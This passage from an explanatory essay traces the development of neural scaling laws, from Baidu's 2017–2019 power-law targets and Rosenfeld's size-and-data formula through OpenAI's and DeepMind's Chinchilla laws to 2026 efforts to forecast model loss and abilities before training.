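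Amodei said the practice environments are meant to cover a broad range of tasks. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly. GPT-2 trained on a wide range of web pages and could continue a list of house sizes and prices by roughly working out how they were related, though it had never seen the task in that form. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as the range of tasks widens.

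This addresses the resources that learning requires better than it addresses where the knowledge comes from. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code moves closer to what Sutton wants, because the reward comes from checking an answer rather than from matching what a person wrote. Amodei reports that with this training, performance on a wide variety of tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time. He is a little less sure about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

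### Algorithms and computation in 2026

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, the loss after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was first author of OpenAI's scaling-law paper of January 2020. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years, but that computation was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), his reason was that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use computation. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and 10^26 is about 320 times the number used to train GPT-3.

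This supports Sutton if the new algorithms are better general methods of learning, which is what he asked for, but counts against him if they contain hand-written expertise in law or chemistry. Some of Kaplan's figures suggest reinforcement learning. The successive models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning is a general method, but 机器之心 also reports that Anthropic runs thousands of environments for it. To the extent that people design these one by one, Brooks's complaint that human ingenuity has only been moved elsewhere applies again.

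Amodei's claim that cleverness matters little is harder to reconcile with Kaplan's statement. One defence is that much of the cleverness itself comes from computation. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45. Doubling the computation available for experiments then speeds up progress by 37 percent, even with the same researchers. However, the exponents are assumptions, and they give labour slightly more weight than computation.

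Algorithms and computation are also difficult to separate because some improvements help mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where one architectural change saves a factor of 1.1 in computation at 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 at 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues measured such an effect, finding that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Part of what counts as algorithmic progress would then have helped little without larger training runs.

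Kaplan's statement counts most against reading the essay as a forecast that C alone determines how good a model will be. A curve like the one Branwen extrapolated describes a single way of training, and developers keep changing how they train. The pretraining loss of Anthropic's released models fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview, in April 2026, to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest it had released by early December. Most of the models it released that year stayed below 10^26 operations.

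## September 2019 onwards: using the curves to predict larger models

Two papers posted online in September 2019 used error curves from smaller networks to make predictions about larger ones. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) calculated how much data and how many parameters it would take to reach ambitious targets on Baidu's tasks. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted a single formula to results from small networks and checked its predictions against larger ones. OpenAI and DeepMind soon applied similar formulas to much larger language models, and by 2026 some researchers were publishing forecasts before they started training.

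### Baidu's targets

For each task, the Baidu researchers took the power law measured in 2017, chose a target error with the help of experts and earlier studies, and calculated how much data it would take to reach that target. For word models, the loss in nats is 13.0/D^0.066, where D is the number of words. At 768 million words this gives 3.37, the best result at the time. The target was 2.48, which is lower by a factor of 1.36, so reaching it would take about 100 times as much data (1.36^(1/0.066)). Since the best model size grew as D^0.68, the network would also have to be about 23 times larger.

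| Task | Best error then | Target | Data needed | Increase in data | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, by word | 3.37 nats | 2.48 nats | 77 billion words | 100 times | 23.8 billion |
| Language, by character | 1.30 bits | 0.70 bits | 3.4 trillion characters | 971 times | 146 billion |
| Translation | 28% | 12% | 97 billion word pieces | 750 times | 18.9 billion |
| Speech | 9.5% | 4% | 14 billion characters | 33 times | 727 million |
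| Images | 19.4% | 5% | 103 million images | 81 times | 732 million |

On one chip of the time, a single pass through the 77 billion words would have taken 84 years. The researchers worked out how 2,048 chips and a network design that needed less computation could cut this to about a week.

These power laws have no floor, but the language targets lay close to an estimated lower bound on the entropy of English, the unpredictability that no model can remove. A real curve must flatten before it reaches that bound. A curve with a floor, 1.5 + 15.1/D^0.101, fits the 2017 measurements about as well as the power law does. The two curves stay within 1 percent of each other over the range of data used to train the Baidu word models, about 770,000 to 310 million words.

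| Words of training data | 13.0/D^0.066 | 1.5 + 15.1/D^0.101 |
|---|---|---|
| 770,000 | 5.31 | 5.34 |
| 15 million | 4.37 | 4.35 |
| 310 million | 3.58 | 3.60 |
| 77 billion | 2.49 | 2.70 |
| 310 billion | 2.27 | 2.54 |

If the curve includes the floor, reaching 2.48 nats takes about 575 billion words, more than seven times Baidu's figure. By 310 billion words, the pure power law already predicts a loss well below 2.48 nats, which would be impossible if 2.48 were the entropy of English.

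Language models passed the projected sizes within a year. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about 210 billion words at 1.4 tokens per word, the average in OpenAI's earlier web collection. GPT-3 therefore had seven times the parameters and nearly three times the data that Baidu had projected for its word model. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla reached the equivalent of 1.97 nats per word on a set of Wikipedia articles. This is well below Baidu's target of 2.48, but the text was different, and some of it may have been in the training data. Both models were Transformers, so their results do not test Baidu's curve for LSTMs. Chinchilla's result does show that 2.48 nats per word is not a general lower limit for English text.

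The image target has proved harder to reach. Google's CoCa, a 2022 network with about 2 billion parameters, learned from billions of images and still misclassified about 9 percent of the ImageNet test images. Its training images came from collections other than ImageNet, so this is not a clean test of the prediction either. A 2021 audit estimated that about 6 percent of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong, which suggests that the target of 5 percent may be at or below the lowest error rate a model can reach.

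### One formula for model size and data

A power law in D alone does not describe the error of a network that is too small for its data. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained networks at 42 to 49 combinations of N and D on each of nine data sets, six of images and three of text. When either N or D was fixed, error fell as a power of the other, then levelled off at a value that depended on the fixed quantity.

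These observations nearly dictate the formula. For a very large network, only the limit set by the data remains, and that limit falls as a power of D towards the irreducible error, so it is E + B/D^β. A smaller network does worse by an amount that falls as a power of N. The simplest formula that fits both is

error = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

This sum grows without limit as N or D approaches zero, but a real network can do no worse than random guessing, which is wrong 99.9 percent of the time among 1,000 equally common classes. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore passed the sum through another function, which levels off at the error rate of random guessing when the sum is large and barely changes the curve's shape when the sum is small. They chose that function for convenience and did not claim that the whole formula was the true law.

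To test extrapolation, they fitted the formula only to networks with up to 1/16 of the full number of parameters, trained on up to 1/8 of the data. On ImageNet, this meant at most 1.6 million parameters and 150,000 images. The predictions for larger networks and data sets were off by 4.5 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7 percent. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the average was 0.5 percent and the standard deviation 1.7 percent. Because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in these averages, the typical miss was larger, at about 6.5 percent for ImageNet and 1.8 percent for WikiText-103 when each average is combined with its standard deviation.

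This procedure took less computation than Baidu's, which required a search for good settings at every size. Rosenfeld and colleagues kept the learning rate and other training settings fixed and changed only the size of the network, usually its width. The formula therefore predicts what the same settings will achieve at a larger size, and better tuning might beat that prediction. The predictions also extended only to modest sizes, with the largest language model at 41 million parameters, and they failed when the small networks did little better than guessing.

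The formula also shows how to spend a fixed amount of computation. C is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer can make the network 1 percent larger and use 1 percent less data at no extra cost. A/N^α then shrinks by about α percent, while B/D^β grows by about β percent. As long as one change outweighs the other, the developer can lower the error by shifting the balance. At the best split they are equal:

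αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

N should therefore grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of C. Rosenfeld and colleagues published this condition but didn't apply it to large language models.

### OpenAI's scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) extended the measurements to Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on up to 23 billion tokens. When nothing else limited it, loss fell as a power law in parameter count N (exponent 0.076), dataset size D (0.095) and compute C (0.050). Kaplan and colleagues described Baidu's two papers as perhaps the closest to their own. Their formula for N and D is similar to Rosenfeld's but has no term for irreducible error. They reached it independently, since Rosenfeld's paper appeared only after they had finished the work.

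Kaplan and colleagues disagreed with Baidu about how data should grow with model size. The number of parameters in Baidu's best word models grew with the amount of data as D^0.68, so a network with ten times the parameters went with about 30 times the data. Kaplan and colleagues found that data need grow only as N^0.74 to keep overfitting small, or about 5.5 times for the same increase in parameters. To some extent the two groups were answering different questions. Baidu looked for the network size that did best on a given data set. Kaplan and colleagues ended training once the test loss stopped falling, and expected that a larger network would always do better under that rule.

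To minimize computation, they recommended even less data, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. Ten times the parameters would then need only 2.3 times the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this seems to contradict their own exponents, since loss falls faster with data than with parameters. Applying Rosenfeld's condition to their formula for N and D gives N growing as C^0.56. They derived 0.73 from separate measurements of how loss falls during training, and these measurements turned out to be the weak part of their analysis.

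Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends ending but calculated that they could not all continue. If data grew as slowly as they recommended, the limit set by data would fall only as about C^−0.03, where C is compute, while their main curve fell as C^−0.05. Eventually the main curve would fall below that limit. They put the crossing at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token, uncertain by a factor of ten either way. They conjectured that this loss might be roughly the entropy of language.

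Later training runs are large enough to check this forecast. A run of 10^26 operations is about 1.2 million petaflop/s-days, more than 100 times the estimated crossing point. But later developers had stopped following the recommendation that produced the contradiction. If D grows as the square root of C, the limit set by data falls as C^−0.0475, almost as fast as the main curve, and the two cross only at a scale far out of reach.

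### Chinchilla and the return of the sum

The revised recommendation came from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They fitted

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

which is Rosenfeld's sum without the correction for guessing. They did not cite Rosenfeld and colleagues, and derived the sum from a standard way of dividing up a model's error: the entropy of text, the shortfall of even a perfectly trained network of limited size, and the cost of training it on limited data for a limited time. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) groups the two formulas together as laws in both model size and data.

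Hoffmann and colleagues used this formula and two other methods to find the best split. They found that N should grow as C^0.46 to C^0.50 and D as C^0.50 to C^0.54, so a model with ten times the parameters should be trained on roughly ten times the data. They traced part of the disagreement with OpenAI to the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule however long a model trained, which made short runs perform worse than they could have and understated the benefit of training smaller models on more data. Gundlach and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's models were small and that its parameter counts left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

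DeepMind compared Chinchilla directly with Gopher, one of its earlier models. Chinchilla used about the same amount of computation, but it had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much data.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size, 406.4/N^0.34 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
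| Loss from limited data, 410.7/D^0.28 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss, including the floor | 1.99 | 1.94 |

For Gopher, the two sides of the least-compute condition are 0.018 and 0.070, so it was far too large for its data. The two sides are closer for Chinchilla, at 0.028 and 0.046. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a varied text collection and answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad exam, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

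One successful run does not confirm every constant in the formula. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed DeepMind's data and refitted the formula, finding a data exponent of about 0.37 rather than 0.28. The new fit still supported increasing N and D about equally, but such differences greatly affect predictions far outside the measured range. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed a slight curvature at high compute and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

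### Forecasting loss

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a prominent example. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code. It did this by fitting a power law with a floor to smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The prediction closely matched the actual loss. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training computation, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

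Marin, an open research project, has since published forecasts before training its models, so nobody could choose a formula afterwards to fit the result. One forecast was for a language model with 25 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the final loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast, which took 300 times less computation than the run. Marin then forecast a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. In May 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reported that the actual loss was lower, so the forecast was somewhat too high.

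The method also works outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a formula to models of particle collisions, then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much computation as any model in the fit. The formula's predictions were off by at most 0.66 percent.

Percentages of this kind can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. In DeepMind's formula, training can't remove 1.69 of Chinchilla's predicted 1.94 nats, so an error of 1 percent in the total is about 8 percent of the part that training can still reduce. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a looser fit. A formula fitted to models with 14 and 30 million parameters predicted results for models 2 to 20 times larger with a typical error of about 8 percent, compared with 5 percent on the models used for fitting. That 8 percent is more than the word models of 2017 gained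 from doubling their data, though the paper calls the result a clean transfer. The test was made harder by runs that repeated the same text up to 64 times.

Li and Maddison (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*. The formula fitted DeepMind's full set of measurements well, but when they fitted it only to the runs that used less computation, its predictions became worse for those that used more. In their own experiments, with models of up to 2 billion parameters, it extrapolated well to about 20 times more computation than the fitted runs used, but its predictions deteriorated quickly from 100 times.

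Their alternative simulates training as a series of noisy steps down a simple curved surface, and also accounts for batch size. On the held-out runs, across a roughly 1,000-fold gap in computation, its error score was 2.5, against 9.0 for the Chinchilla formula. The Chinchilla formula had scored better on the runs used for fitting, 0.8 against 2.8, so choosing between them by closeness of fit would have meant choosing the worse predictor.

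Zhao and Ren (2026) note in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* that real curves bend away from a single power law, but that fitting a more flexible formula, a sum of several power laws, to a narrow range of small models can turn slight noise into large extrapolation errors. Their method finds starting values for the fit from differences between losses, which cancel the floor. Its average error was 5.9 percent on held-out results from the Pythia family, whose models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Small models also leave the floor uncertain, as in the word-model example. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes how estimating the floor makes a forecast more uncertain, as does predicting further beyond the measured range.

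Published successes may also make forecasting from small models look more reliable than it is. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models. The best recent forecasts came from groups that controlled the whole training recipe and designed their small runs for forecasting. A developer who changes the data or the optimizer between the small runs and the large one has less reason to trust the curve.

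### Forecasting abilities

Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. Chinchilla's score on the MMLU exam is an example of how hard ability was to forecast. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach 57.1 percent by June 2022 and 63.4 percent a year later. Chinchilla had passed both figures by March 2022.

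Some abilities have proved predictable. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success rate on a selection of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computation. But it also reported that earlier models did worse on a test of reasoning about past decisions as they got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

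One approach is to forecast the loss, then the test score that usually goes with it. Marin does this for MMLU and for tests of programming and school mathematics. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* supports the second step, because models trained on repeated or paraphrased text fell on the same curve relating validation loss to performance on other tasks. However, those models were small, and the measure of performance was a kind of loss on the test answers, which changes more smoothly than the share of problems solved.

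*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to training computation, without using the loss. Its forecasts for models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation were off by less than 3 percentage points on average. They extrapolated much less far than the 300-fold forecast of Marin's loss, and the fit left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because their results were too noisy. The method therefore needs models that already show some of the ability, and cannot predict when larger models will begin to succeed at a task that is still beyond all of them.
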